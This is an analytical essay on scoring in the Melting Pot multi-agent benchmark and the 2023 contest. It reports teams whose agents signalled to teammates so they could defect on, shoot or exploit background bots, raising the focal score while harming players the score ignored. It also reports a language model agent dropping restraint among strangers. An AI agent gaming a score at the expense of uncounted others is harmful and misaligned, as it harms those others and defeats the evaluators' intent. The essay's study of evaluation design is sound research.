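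Rescaling can also break the tie between always contributing and never contributing, because it changes how much each scenario counts. Suppose the gap between the best and worst agents is 2 points in the three-visitor scenario and 0.5 in the four-resident one. Rescaling then shrinks the contributors' loss in the first scenario from 0.14 to 0.07 and raises their gain in the second from 0.14 to 0.29, so they lead by 0.11 on average. If the two gaps were swapped, they would trail by 0.11.

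### The learner and the developer

Neither selfish nor prosocial training uses the focal score as its reward, and agents train before anyone divides the players into focal and background. In the linear game, a selfish learner loses 1 − *r*/*N*, or 0.71 points, each time it contributes, even if it will later be tested as one of six residents. A prosocial learner receives the average reward of all players, which rises by (*r* − 1)/*N*, or 0.14 points, with each contribution, so it learns to contribute even if it will later be tested as a lone visitor.

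Training can also lie between these two extremes. Guo and colleagues tested reward exchange, in which each agent keeps a share *s* of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Under their formula, each contribution an agent makes in the linear game changes its reward by *r*/*N* − *s*, so the agent gains by contributing if *s* is less than *r*/*N*, about 0.29 in the example. A focal player's contribution raises the focal score if 1/*m* is less than *r*/*N*. Scoring a group of *m* focal players therefore sets the same threshold as training agents that keep 1/*m* of their reward. In the example, agents lose by contributing if they keep a third of their reward and gain if they keep a quarter, which matches the change of sign between three and four players.

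An agent with an incentive to contribute may still not learn to contribute well. In Guo and colleagues' Clean Up experiments, where all the players trained together and met no strangers, the mean return was 0 with individual rewards. It was 1,780 when agents valued a reward to another player half as much as their own, and 970 when everyone shared a single reward. The results varied a good deal between runs. Guo and colleagues suggest that full sharing makes it hard for an agent to tell which of its actions produced a reward, and lets some agents do nothing while others earn rewards for them.

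People also depart from the selfish calculation. Contributing nothing was the best individual strategy in every group that Isaac and colleagues tested, yet groups of 40 and 100 provided the public good more efficiently than groups of 4 and 10. *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) had earlier found less free riding when the marginal per-capita return was higher, even where that return was too low to make giving profitable.

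A developer can train several populations with different rewards, score them, and submit the best. The choice depends on the focal per-capita return, and so on *m*/*N*, whatever rewards were used in training. In the linear game with *r* = 2, a developer choosing between a selfish and a prosocial population would pick the selfish one for a test with three visitors and the prosocial one for a test with four residents. If a winning population free rides, its training may have made it selfish, or its developer may have tried several populations and kept the one that scored best.

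The exploiters also follow the learner's incentive, which matches the focal score only when there is a single focal player. The reward-sharing exploiters that Leibo and colleagues suggest would instead train on the focal per-capita return.

Whether the developer selects whole populations or individual agents also matters. Suppose that three of four residents contribute in the linear game and the bots do not. The three each get −0.14 and the fourth gets 0.86, for an average of 0.11. If the fourth also contributes, all four get 0.14, which lowers the fourth's return but raises the average. A developer comparing the two populations would prefer the one in which all four contribute, but a developer who copied the highest-earning agent from the first population into every slot would get a population that contributes nothing.

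## What a single ranking over both modes rewards

Researchers usually want one number for each training method, so they average over resident, visitor and half-and-half scenarios. In the linear game, such an average would favour selfish training if most of its weight fell on scenarios with few focal players, and prosocial training if most fell on scenarios with many. Readers can check this in the real games, because Leibo and colleagues published each agent's return in each scenario of their 2021 experiments.

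They trained every agent for a billion steps, and the selfish and prosocial versions of an algorithm had the same network and differed only in the reward they learned from. (In a purely competitive game the average reward of all players is always zero, so it teaches a prosocial agent nothing.)

### Prisoner's Dilemma in different company

Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix suits the comparison well, because its six scenarios cover both modes and several kinds of bot. The two versions of A3C earned these returns per focal player:

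| Test | Players | Selfish A3C | Prosocial A3C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 8 focal | 7.1 | 20.0 |
| Scenario 0 (visitor) | 1 focal, 7 cooperators | 30.9 | 5.7 |
| Scenario 1 (resident) | 6 focal, 2 cooperators | 10.7 | 13.7 |
| Scenario 2 (resident) | 6 focal, 2 defectors | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Scenario 3 (half-and-half) | 4 focal, 4 bots that seek out cooperators | 8.2 | 3.2 |
| Scenario 4 (visitor) | 1 focal, 7 reciprocators that forgive one defection | 52.3 | 8.7 |
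| Scenario 5 (visitor) | 1 focal, 7 reciprocators that forgive none | 32.9 | 9.1 |
| Universalization | 8 copies of one focal agent | 7.1 | 19.1 |

Anyone who looked only at training would have chosen the prosocial agents, which earned almost three times as much among themselves, but these agents came out ahead in only one of the six scenarios.

The next table averages the performance scores of all three algorithms by mode. These averages were recalculated from the published returns and do not appear in Leibo and colleagues' paper.

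| Scenarios averaged | A3C selfish | A3C prosocial | OPRE selfish | OPRE prosocial | V-MPO selfish | V-MPO prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two resident | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Three visitor | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| All six | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

On the resident scenarios alone, prosocial training would rank slightly ahead of selfish training for A3C and V-MPO and level with it for OPRE. Selfish training ranks far ahead for all three algorithms on the visitor scenarios, and also on the average of all six scenarios.

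The size of the gaps matters more here than the number of scenarios in each mode. Prosocial A3C leads by 0.05 in resident mode and trails by 0.67 in visitor mode. Without the half-and-half scenario, the two versions would tie only if resident scenarios had about 93% of the weight, which means 13 or 14 resident scenarios for every visitor scenario.

The prosocial population's small lead in resident mode also depends on which bots are present. Prosocial residents do better than selfish ones when the bots are two cooperators, but with two defectors the selfish residents lead by 0.95 to 0.79, because they give the defectors less to take. One more resident scenario with the same result as scenario 2 would put selfish A3C ahead in resident mode too.

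In Scenario 3, the head count is a limited guide. The bots look for partners they have seen collecting green resources, so a group of cooperators attracts them, and the prosocial agents earned less than half as much as the selfish ones. If players had met at random, four focal players out of eight would have gained 0.29 points per encounter by all switching from red to green.

### Why reciprocators did not protect cooperation

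The results in scenarios 4 and 5 are the most surprising in the table. The bots there are reciprocators, and the designers expected the best visitor to cooperate until near the end of the episode. But in scenario 4, selfish A3C earned six times as much as prosocial A3C.

A rough calculation suggests that selfish A3C earned most of its return by defecting against bots that were still cooperating. A bot in scenario 4 forgives one defection, so a visitor can take the top payoff of 4 points from it twice. That makes 56 points across seven bots, and selfish A3C earned 52.3. In scenario 5 a bot starts defecting after the visitor defects once, which leaves 28 points to take, and selfish A3C earned 32.9. The other 4.9 points could come from encounters in which both players defect, which pay 1 point each.

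The retaliation therefore came too late to deter a visitor that could move on to the next bot. The 2021 rules made this easier by letting a defector keep its stock, so it could meet one cooperator after another without gathering again.

Prosocial A3C's low return as a visitor is harder to explain. It earned 5.7 points among seven bots that almost always cooperate, compared with 20.0 among its own population. Defection by the bots can hardly explain that drop, so it probably had fewer encounters or spent more time out of the game. One possible reason is the rule that, in a tie, the player that was hit has to leave. Which of two cooperators leaves makes little difference to the group's average reward, so an agent trained on that reward may never learn to fire first. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, part of the visitor penalty comes from a habit that was harmless in training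 and has little to do with generosity.

### Universalization mode

The last row of the first table comes from a test without any strangers. In universalization mode, the test draws one policy π from the focal population *f* and puts a copy of it in every slot. The score is the average return of those copies,

E over π drawn from *f* of (1/*N*) · Σ *R*ᵢ(π, π, …, π).

In self-play, by contrast, the players are different members of the population and can rely on one another's habits. Leibo and colleagues describe the test with the question "how would you like it if everyone behaved like you?" They cite moral psychology research that found that people, at least in some cultures, judge actions partly by asking this question.

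The test gives low scores both to agents that never contribute and to agents that only contribute, because each kind is profitable or useful only when others behave differently. In the Clean Up population of two specialist cleaners and five eaters, the test has a 5 in 7 chance of drawing an eater. Seven copies of it let pollution build up in the river until no apples grow, so they earn almost nothing. Otherwise the test draws a cleaner, and seven copies of it also earn almost nothing, because they keep the river clean but leave the apples uneaten.

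Scores can therefore fall sharply between self-play and universalization even when the population did well with unfamiliar players. In Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, players carry molecules around to keep two cycles of reactions running. Selfish OPRE earned 237.9 in self-play and between 138.6 and 177.6 in the four scenarios with bots, but only 1.5 in universalization. Each agent had learned a part that worked only if others played the remaining parts. Prosocial V-MPO's return in Clean Up fell in the same way, from 188.6 in self-play to 13.5 in universalization.

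Prisoner's Dilemma has no separate jobs to share out, so its universalization scores stay close to the self-play scores. In such a game, the test mainly measures how well a disposition does when every player has it. In Commons Harvest: Open, an extreme case, apples stop growing back once players strip a patch bare. Copies of the selfish agents earned about 16 points each, while players acting at random earned 30.3, probably because they ate slowly enough for the apples to recover.

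Every player in this mode is focal, so including it in an average helps prosocial agents in a social dilemma. For A3C in Prisoner's Dilemma, counting it as a seventh test would lower the selfish version's average from 0.79 to 0.72 and raise the prosocial version's from 0.39 to 0.46.

A research group could also train its agents in this mode, since it needs no bots. The mode would then no longer test how agents cope with anything new. Leibo and colleagues included the mode because it helps to diagnose failures.

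### The mix of modes in the whole suite

The scenario descriptions for the first release list 35 visitor scenarios, 23 resident ones and 24 with equal numbers of focal players and bots, plus 17 universalization tests. A plain average over the 82 scenarios with bots gives visitor mode 43% of the weight and resident mode 28%. Averaging within each game first, so that every game counts equally, raises the shares only to 45% and 32%.

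These proportions result from the social situations the designers wanted to cover, not from an estimate of how often an agent will be in the minority. A car manufacturer that expected its cars to make up most of the traffic would want a different average from one that expected to sell a few hundred. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that any ranking depends on how much weight each scenario gets, and call their own averaging simple.

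Prisoner's Dilemma could be an unusual game, so the table below repeats the comparison for every game in the suite that is not purely competitive. It compares each algorithm's prosocial version with its selfish version and counts which had the higher published return. It leaves out scenario 6 of Clean Up, which could add at most three wins to either side.

| Test | Prosocial higher | Selfish higher | Equal |
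|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23 | 22 | 6 |
| Resident scenarios | 29 | 35 | 2 |
| Half-and-half scenarios | 1 | 25 | 1 |
| Visitor scenarios | 11 | 79 | 0 |

Prosocial and selfish training were level in self-play and close in resident mode, but selfish training won almost nine in ten visitor comparisons. With the same games and bots but only resident scenarios, the comparison between them would have been far less one-sided.

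The counts give a tiny difference the same weight as a large one. All of an agent's results in a game come from one training run, so a single lucky run can produce several wins. The modes also contain different games. Stag Hunt, for instance, has no resident scenarios, and Commons Harvest: Open has no visitor scenarios. Four of the nine half-and-half scenarios come from the two Chemistry games, where prosocial agents did badly regardless of who they played with.

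### Failed training and exploitable agents

Leibo and colleagues give two main reasons why prosocial agents fell behind. First, the agents had practised only with other cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. Second, training with a shared reward makes it hard for an agent to tell which of its own actions helped (the credit assignment problem) and can produce lazy agents that leave the work to others.

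Self-play scores help separate the two explanations. Prosocial training directly optimizes the group's average return in self-play. If it produces a lower average than selfish training, it has failed at its own objective, and exploitation by strangers cannot be the cause because self-play includes no strangers. This happened in 22 of the 51 self-play comparisons. In Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, for example, prosocial OPRE earned 5.1 points, while selfish OPRE earned 237.9.

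In another 23 cases the prosocial version did better in self-play, so its training had worked at least to that extent. Those agents beat their selfish counterparts in 26 of 38 comparisons in resident scenarios, but in only 7 of 47 in visitor scenarios. Poor training therefore explains much of the prosocial agents' weakness in resident mode but very little of their weakness in visitor mode.

Exploitation does not explain all of the visitor results either. In Stag Hunt, two players do best when both choose "stag", but choosing it alone is risky. Prosocial OPRE scored higher than selfish OPRE in self-play, 41.6 against 29.5. Each also visited seven bots that mostly chose stag, which made the bots ideal partners for a cooperator. In those visits, prosocial OPRE earned 16.4 and selfish OPRE earned 34.1.

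Something similar happened in Bach or Stravinsky, where two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which. The two versions of A3C earned almost the same in self-play, 10.8 and 10.2. Among bots that always chose Bach, the selfish version earned 8.3 and the prosocial one 1.9. The prosocial agents seem to have learned to fit in with one another without learning to watch an unfamiliar partner and adjust. Selfish agents have a more direct incentive to do that, because they lose the full value of a failed encounter instead of an eighth of it.

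Clean Up is the main exception, accounting for 6 of the 11 visitor wins. Leibo and colleagues found that only prosocial training produced policies there that were clearly better than random play. Prosocial A3C and V-MPO won even when the bots did all the cleaning and the visitor only had to eat. The selfish agents had trained in groups where nobody kept the river clean, so they had few apples to practise collecting. Prosocial training had made agents better at harvesting, which is the skill a visitor needs to free ride.

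### A different result in version 2.0

When Agapiou and colleagues repeated the comparison for version 2.0, prosocial agents again did worse overall. But this time they did best in Prisoner's Dilemma, as well as in Clean Up, Stag Hunt and the open and partnership versions of Commons Harvest.

For Prisoner's Dilemma, this reverses the 2021 result, although the game's name and the definitions of the two kinds of training did not change. The new payoffs are an unlikely cause, since they raised the reward for defecting on a cooperator. The new rule on leaving the game is a more likely cause, because it applies to both players and so prevents a defector from defecting on one cooperator after another with the same stock.

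The scenarios also changed. Version 2.0 has a two-player form of the game, and a test with one focal player and one bot belongs to neither mode. Whole-game averages show that the advantage of selfish training in the 2021 game was not a general property of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they don't separate the effects of these changes.

The order of the algorithms also changed. In 2021, V-MPO came first, followed by OPRE and A3C. In version 2.0 (2022), A3C, renamed ACB, came first and OPRE last. Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason is PopArt, a component that keeps learning stable when rewards differ greatly in size. Only V-MPO had it in 2021, but all three had it in 2022. If one component can move an algorithm from last place to first, small differences between algorithms in such a ranking are weak evidence of how well they handle strangers.

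Both papers broadly conclude from the mixed results that an agent that did well across the suite would have to balance self-interest and prosociality according to its situation. None of the six kinds of agent did this reliably.

### Later agents and language models

Research since then has tested stronger agents, but much of it reports averages over a game's scenarios or changes the test. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used advantage alignment to train agents for social dilemmas. It reports an average score of 1.63 on the Commons Harvest: Open scenarios of Melting Pot 2.0, well above the selfish and prosocial baselines, on a scale that sets the random agent at 0 and a selfish exploiter at 1.

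A score above 1 is easier to reach in this game than it sounds, because selfish exploiters also strip the orchard. On the same scale, prosocial V-MPO would have averaged about 1.59 over the two scenarios in the 2021 version. The two versions differ, so this figure can't be used to compare the agents. Both 2021 scenarios were in resident mode, where a group that restrains itself keeps much of the benefit, so a high average there isn't evidence that the same agents would do well as visitors.

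*Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trained agents on five Melting Pot games and tested them on a sixth, so both the game and the other players were new to them. A low score in such a test can come from unfamiliar rules, a cause that Melting Pot's own protocol tries to exclude.

Tešić and colleagues report that, among entries to the 2023 contest that played the full 80 episodes, scores tended to be lower in scenarios labelled as testing a visitor's abilities. Differences in raw reward between games do not explain this, because the scores were already on the version 2.0 scale. The result shows that visiting remained hard for newer agents, but not whether selfish or prosocial agents did better as visitors.

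The two modes have also been used to evaluate agents built on large language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest in which such agents met in text-based simulated worlds, where they haggled over prices, for example, or had to decide whether to join a strike. As in Melting Pot, every world had a resident and a visitor form.

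In the protocol proposed by Smith and colleagues, the score instead depends on the proportion of all players, focal and background, that follow jointly cooperative strategies. The protocol also requires scenarios in which an agent can reach its own goals only by finding gains for both sides. With this score, a visitor that defected against seven cooperators would get 7/8, and one that joined them would get 1. The focal per-capita return ranks these two visitors in the opposite order. The drawback of the proposed score is that somebody must decide in advance what counts as cooperation in each world, whereas Melting Pot only requires adding up rewards.

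In *OpenSocialJax* (October 2026), Guo, Fang and colleagues tested eight language models in extended versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest. The rules of each world were partly hidden, and the agents had five trials to discover them. In one part, all five players ran on the same model, which comes close to universalization mode. In the other, five different models played together, so each was a minority of one.

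Claude Opus 5.5 earned the most in both games when it played with copies of itself. In Clean Up, the copies also divided the work, each watching which tools the others were using to clean the river and choosing one that complemented them. Copies of a single policy can therefore divide work if the policy, unlike those of the specialists in Metabolic Cycles, responds to what it sees.

In the mixed group, the same model kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped. Its return fell far below what it had earned among its copies, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. The group collected more apples than any single-model team except the Claude Opus 5.5 team. A score based on each model's own return would count the cleaner's loss but not what the other four gained from its cleaning.

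In the harvesting game, Claude Opus 5.5 adapted instead. When playing with its copies, it had let apples grow back for longer than any other model did. It stopped doing this when playing with strangers, and wrote in one of its notes, "Apples held back mostly go to others". Its return fell to the level of the rest, and the orchard died as early as it did when the other models played with their own copies.

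The results resemble the 2021 pattern, in which the agents that did best among themselves lost their lead among strangers, but they do not directly replicate it. Guo and colleagues ran only three configurations of each game, and the strangers were other language models that changed their behaviour between trials, rather than Melting Pot's fixed bots. They also compared models from different companies, which differ in skill as well as in willingness to cooperate. A direct test would place one model in the existing resident and visitor scenarios, with instructions to pursue its own reward in some runs and the group's in others.

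## The 2023 contest: what teams did to raise the focal score

Leibo and colleagues tested general-purpose learning methods that nobody had tailored to the test, as did Agapiou and colleagues. In 2023 the Cooperative AI Foundation, MIT and Google DeepMind held a contest at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which teams tried to get the highest focal per-capita return. More than 600 people in over 100 teams competed for $10,000 in prizes. The contest is the best evidence so far of what happens when people optimise this score. One of the organisers' aims, announced through NeurIPS, was to see how current definitions of cooperative intelligence affect the solutions people come up with.

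### The rules of the contest

Each team submitted a focal population for each of four substrates: Clean Up, the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, Territory: Rooms and Allelopathic Harvest. Trivedi and colleagues describe three phases:

| Phase | Scenarios | Teams | Episodes per scenario | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 73 | 4 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 of the 51 held-out | 23 | 20 | 8 |
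| Final | All 51 held-out | 23 | 80 | 8 |

During development, teams could read the code of the bots and use the public scenarios in any way they liked, which Melting Pot's usual protocol forbids. The held-out scenarios had new bots whose code stayed secret. For ten days, however, teams saw their scores on the 12 practice scenarios and could adjust their agents in response. Since the organisers took these 12 from the final 51, the teams had already received feedback on almost a quarter of the final test. For the final, each team chose up to three of its earlier submissions, and the best of them counted. (Eight weaker submissions played only 20 episodes per scenario.)

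Scores were on the version 2.0 scale, where the best baseline in each scenario gets 1. AIcrowd averaged a team's scenario scores within each substrate, then averaged the four results. The best baseline can differ between scenarios, and no single baseline could average more than 1, but eight teams did. Scores have no upper limit, so a very high score in one substrate can make up for poor scores in others.

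Judging by their descriptions, 12 of the public scenarios put the focal players in the minority (visitor mode) and 10 put them in the majority (resident mode). Clean Up had nine public scenarios and Allelopathic Harvest had three, so each Allelopathic Harvest scenario counted three times as much as each Clean Up scenario on the public leaderboard.

### What the organisers wanted to measure

The organisers defined cooperative intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare", across a wide range of environments and partners. Trivedi and colleagues took social welfare to be the sum of all players' returns,

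*w* = *R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ,

where *n* is the number of players, bots included. They mention other ways of combining the returns, such as giving priority to the worst-off player, and chose the sum for simplicity.

The score they assigned to a training method *F* was

CI(*F*) = average over scenarios of the focal per-capita return.

The bots' returns are part of *w* but not of CI. To connect *w* and CI, the organisers used only scenarios in which an agent can achieve its goals while promoting social welfare. They treated a high focal return in these scenarios as a sign of cooperative intelligence.

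This condition guarantees that cooperation is possible, but for the metric to work, cooperation must also be necessary for a high score. The Cooperative AI Foundation's contest announcement, *Melting Pot Contest 2023*, stated this stronger condition to participants: agents had to cooperate to attain a high per-capita return.

Prisoner's Dilemma shows how the two conditions differ. A lone visitor among cooperators can earn 3 points per encounter by cooperating, and its hosts also earn 3, so the scenario passes the organisers' test. But if the visitor defects, it earns 5 points under the contest's payoffs, while the pair's total falls from 6 to 5. The public scenarios included a visit to unconditional cooperators and a visit to altruistic cleaners in Clean Up.

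The organisers also trusted the metric because they assumed that agents trained by reinforcement learning would not exploit the difference between focal and background players. That is plausible for agents trained only by self-play, since they never meet a bot and can't learn to treat one differently. But the contest also accepted hand-written policies, and the organisers had not accounted for what those could do.

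### A winner without any learning

The winning team, Marlshmallows, submitted a separate set of hand-written rules for each game. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes these rules in enough detail to compare them with the incentives in each mode.

In Clean Up, the focal agents first walk to the west wall and stand side by side. At step 35, the two closest to the water become cleaners and the others become harvesters. Agents that don't reach the wall in time also become cleaners. Any group of copies can divide the work this way after the episode begins, which solves the problem that independent draws create for fixed specialists.

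The cleaners leave for the orchard if they have seen no dirt for 20 steps, or if they have recently seen enough other players in the water (two for one cleaner, three for the other). They go back to cleaning when they run out of apples. These rules suit the focal score in both modes, because the two cleaners keep cleaning and sustain the orchard when the bots around them only eat, but join the harvesters and free ride when several bots clean.

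The rules for Prisoner's Dilemma are much simpler. An agent collects red "defect" resources whenever it can see any, and green ones only if it can't. Once it has two of either colour, it approaches the nearest available player. The description includes no rule for treating teammates differently from bots, so two teammates who meet will often defect on each other and earn 1 point each instead of 3.

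In Territory: Rooms, the agents do distinguish teammates from bots. Each agent begins with a fixed sequence of turns and shots from its claiming beam. If a neighbour does not perform the same sequence, the agent classifies it as a bot. An agent can usually see only four of the other eight players at the start, so two players who meet later must each fire the claiming beam to identify themselves. The agents treat any player that fires the beam more than eight times as a bot, because a teammate has at most eight other players to identify itself to.

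The agents claim walls that are unclaimed or belong to bots. From step 70, or earlier if a bot enters their room, they also break through walls to reach others they can claim, stay out of the bots' line of fire, and attack during the short delay after a bot fires. In Allelopathic Harvest, they replant berries in red and shoot players marked green who come within range.

The contest's rules allowed agents to communicate through their actions, though they had no separate channel for messages. A team could also submit a single policy for all its focal slots. Every focal agent could then recognize a signal built into that policy, while a bot would give the right response only by accident.

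### What other teams were aiming for

Several other teams also looked for ways to recognise their own agents. The second-placed team, from Xiamen University, used reinforcement learning with the sum of all its agents' rewards as the reward. Qin, Deng and Deng (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Toward Mixed-Motivation Collaboration*, explain that they wanted focal players in Prisoner's Dilemma to cooperate with each other but cooperate only weakly with bots, or even defect on them. They could not rely on recognition there, so each agent began as either a cooperator or a defector, and defectors were not allowed to start encounters.

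For Territory, the team wanted its agents to be extremely aggressive without fighting each other. At the start, each agent coloured only the middle of the four walls around it to signal to its teammates. In Allelopathic Harvest, the team planned for focal players to turn blue, an unpopular colour, once the berries were uniform in colour.

MeltingTeam, another of the leading entrants, also says in the appendix that agents would ideally cooperate with focal players in Prisoner's Dilemma and defect against background players. When a focal player defects against a cooperating teammate, it gains 2 points and the teammate loses 3, so the focal total falls by 1. When it defects against a cooperating background player, the focal total rises by 2, because the formula leaves out the background player's loss. MeltingTeam found it too hard to tell from images which players were focal, so it trained its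 agents to cooperate with everyone. In its tests, pure cooperation gave a higher average focal return than pure defection.

The team monkey_king also wrote its policies by hand, but its agents were not hostile in every game. In Prisoner's Dilemma, they sought cooperation and switched to defecting only after repeated defections, with the limit set at five. In Territory, they defended their own rooms for the first 100 steps, then gradually became more aggressive, invading thinly claimed rooms from step 200.

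Tess-v1 trained its agents with rewards of its own design, some of which encouraged aggression. In Territory, agents received 0.75 points for capturing a wall and 1 point for removing another player. In Allelopathic Harvest, they first received 1 point for removing anyone who planted a colour other than red, but the team later halved this reward because the agents were shooting too much. In Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the rewards strongly favoured cooperation.

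### What happened to the bots

Trivedi and colleagues compared the focal and background returns of the top 12 teams and found that those with high focal returns often left the bots with low returns. The problem was especially severe for hand-coded and rule-based policies. All the teams faced the same bots in the same scenarios, so apart from chance, differences in the bots' returns reflect how each team's agents behaved.

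In a video of one Territory episode, two focal agents cooperated effectively to remove the only bot, then shared the land and avoided a damaging fight with each other. The focal score includes their gain from the extra land but not the bot's loss.

The appendix gives a milder example from Clean Up, where the bots would start cleaning if a focal agent did. The focal agents lined up to recognise one another, cleaned enough to start the bots off, and then only ate apples. Trivedi and colleagues do not consider this necessarily antisocial. The bots' cleaning keeps the orchard growing for everyone, but the focal agents got this benefit while doing very little cleaning themselves.

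The ranking was statistically solid, as the 95% confidence intervals of the leading teams hardly overlapped. The organisers also calculated the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of the runs and averages the rest. The teams stayed in the same order, but their scores moved much closer together. A few exceptional episodes therefore widened the gaps between teams but did not decide the ranking. This check uses only focal returns, so it can't show whether the best-ranked teams were the most cooperative.

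### Ability profiles

An average over four games and two modes does not show where a team did well. To find out, Trivedi and colleagues labelled each scenario with tags such as "resident", "visitor", "defence" and "flexibility", and estimated the abilities that would best explain each team's pattern of scores. They did this for eight submissions, using the four games and these four tags.

The winner stood out as a visitor and did well on defence and flexibility, but its estimated ability in Prisoner's Dilemma was the lowest of the eight submissions. This fits its habit of collecting red resources and defecting on its own teammates. All eight submissions had low estimates for Prisoner's Dilemma and Allelopathic Harvest, though, so these games were hard for everyone. Team 11 was near the bottom on most abilities but had the highest estimate for Allelopathic Harvest.

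These profiles predict new scores better than a team's overall average does. For the winner, the mean squared error was 0.048 with the average and 0.032 with the profile. A machine-learning model with the same information, but no interpretable abilities, reduced the error to 0.014, so the profile misses part of the pattern.

Tešić and colleagues later reanalysed the contest with seven tags, each marking a demand that tended to go with lower scores. Their model gives each submission a base chance ρ and an ability θ for each demand. The predicted score is the product of seven factors, one per demand, each equal to θ if the scenario makes that demand and ρ if it does not. Adding a demand to a scenario therefore multiplies the predicted score by θ/ρ. The last two columns below show the results of applying this rule to their published estimates for one submission from each of four teams.

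| Submission | Base chance | Visitor ability | Reciprocity ability | Effect of visitor tag | Effect of reciprocity tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 (winner) | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.42 | × 1.16 | × 0.50 |
| Team 2 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.54 | × 0.85 | × 0.63 |
| Team 3 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.61 | × 0.69 | × 0.74 |
| Team 4 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.82 | × 0.63 | × 1.01 |

Most submissions did worse as visitors, but the model predicts that the winner would score 16% higher in a visitor scenario than in an otherwise identical resident scenario. Adding a reciprocity tag to a scenario halves the winner's predicted score but barely changes Team 4's.

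The name "visitor ability" is misleading if it suggests fitting in with the resident bots. The model estimates it from focal returns, so a visitor can get a high value either by exploiting cooperative bots or by learning their conventions. The winner's rules for Clean Up would produce some success through exploitation, since its cleaners leave to eat once the bots are cleaning.

The low value for reciprocity also has more than one possible cause. Tešić and colleagues did not include the games themselves in their model, so if many scenarios tagged "reciprocity" come from Prisoner's Dilemma, a weakness in that game could appear as a lack of reciprocity. Some tags, such as "teaching" and "sanctioning", occurred in exactly the same scenarios, so the data cannot separate those abilities.

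Their main finding is that higher-scoring submissions had higher base chances, meaning they did better in scenarios without any of the seven demands. The differences look small, but they matter because the model multiplies seven factors. With no demands present, a Team 11 submission with a base chance of 0.74 has a predicted score of about 0.13, compared with 0.29 for the winner. Tešić and colleagues think the leaders may have gained much of their advantage where cooperation brought no extra reward. They also acknowledge a more innocent explanation, which is that these agents were simply better at harvesting, navigating and claiming land. The estimates are consistent with both explanations.

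### The metric, the scenarios or the averaging

The metric is one possible cause. Trivedi and colleagues also suspect that the held-out scenarios resembled the public ones more than expected, and that averaging across games let teams win with a few strong results.

Because scores were averaged, a team could win despite a serious weakness. Suppose one team scores 2.7 in one game and 0.7 in the other three, while another scores 1.1 in all four. The first wins with an average of 1.2, even though the second did better in three games. The top two teams showed something of this pattern, excelling in some games and doing very badly in others. Qin and colleagues finished second overall and first in Clean Up, although they had swapped the codes for red and blue in Allelopathic Harvest and did not notice until the last day. But averaging can't explain why the bots did badly, because removing a bot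 in Territory benefits a team within a single scenario.

Careful tuning carried over to the final because the practice and test scenarios were similar. AIcrowd had told teams that both came from the same distribution. The held-out scenarios varied in the number of focal players, the mode and the mixture of bots, but a team that saw its rules fail in the practice scenarios could fix them and expect the improvement to carry over. It also helped that the games themselves were simple. Trivedi and colleagues think trained agents might have had the advantage if the games had been harder for a person to understand.

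However, similarity would reward any well-tuned policy, including one that treated bots kindly. It would also have little effect on the recognition signals, which depend on what teammates do and so work with unfamiliar bots as long as the bots don't happen to copy them. More varied scenarios would have made hand-tuning harder, but the teams would still have had the same reason to favour their own agents.

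The metric is therefore the most likely explanation for why the teams tuned their agents as they did. The strongest evidence is the teams' own accounts. Two teams said that the ideal was to cooperate with focal players and defect on background players, a distinction that matters only because the score counts just the focal players' returns.

All the teams worked under the same score, but hand-coded policies did more harm than learned ones, probably because developers could act on the score in a way that agents training only with their teammates could not. Such agents have no strangers to exploit, while a developer who reads the scoring rule and watches the leaderboard can see that exploiting strangers raises the score and can write this directly into the policy. Tess-v1's reward for removing players shows that a developer can also pass the idea on to a learning agent.

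No team in the contest worked towards a score that included the bots. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the harm came from the metric and how much from the participants, methods and games.

### The organisers' lessons

Trivedi and colleagues concluded that hand-coded policies had overfitted to the focal score more than learned ones, and that the organisers had been wrong to assume nobody would exploit the difference between focal and background players. They thought that ranking teams separately in each game would have stopped teams from winning by doing well in only a few games, and that more varied scenarios would also have helped. They also thought that scoring submissions on several measures of social welfare would have done more to prevent antisocial behaviour.

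Some of the same people organised the 2024 contest for agents built on language models, and they changed other rules as well as the scoring. Smith and colleagues report that all 25 teams had to use the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and could submit only the code around it. The organisers ranked the teams by Elo, the chess rating system, and checked the result with three other ranking methods, which all put the same three teams on top. They also used the leading submissions as background players, so in part of the final test agents faced unfamiliar players that the organisers had not designed.

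Overfitting was still a problem. Several participants reported that their agents scored much higher in the development scenarios than in the final evaluation, which had only 14 held-out scenarios.

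## Counting what happens to the background players

Two years before the contest, Leibo and colleagues had proposed measuring what happens to the background players, but only as a supplement to the focal per-capita return. The organisers did not use this measure to rank the teams.

### Why the main score leaves the bots out

Leibo and colleagues wanted one rigorous and clearly interpretable measure for comparing learning algorithms. An agent's own reward directly reflects how well it copes with unfamiliar players, and including the bots' returns would make the measure harder to interpret. When one agent visits seven bots, seven of the eight returns in the average over all players are the bots', and much of that reward comes from the bots interacting with each other. Comparing visitors within the same scenario cancels any constant contribution from the bots, but their returns still vary randomly,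 so a test may need more episodes to tell two visitors apart.

Agapiou and colleagues add the practical reason that many sensible measures fail somewhere in such a varied suite. Their example is the total return of all players, which is always zero in a purely competitive (zero-sum) game. Rescaling does not help, because the formula for the performance score would divide by the difference between the best and worst agents' totals, which is also zero.

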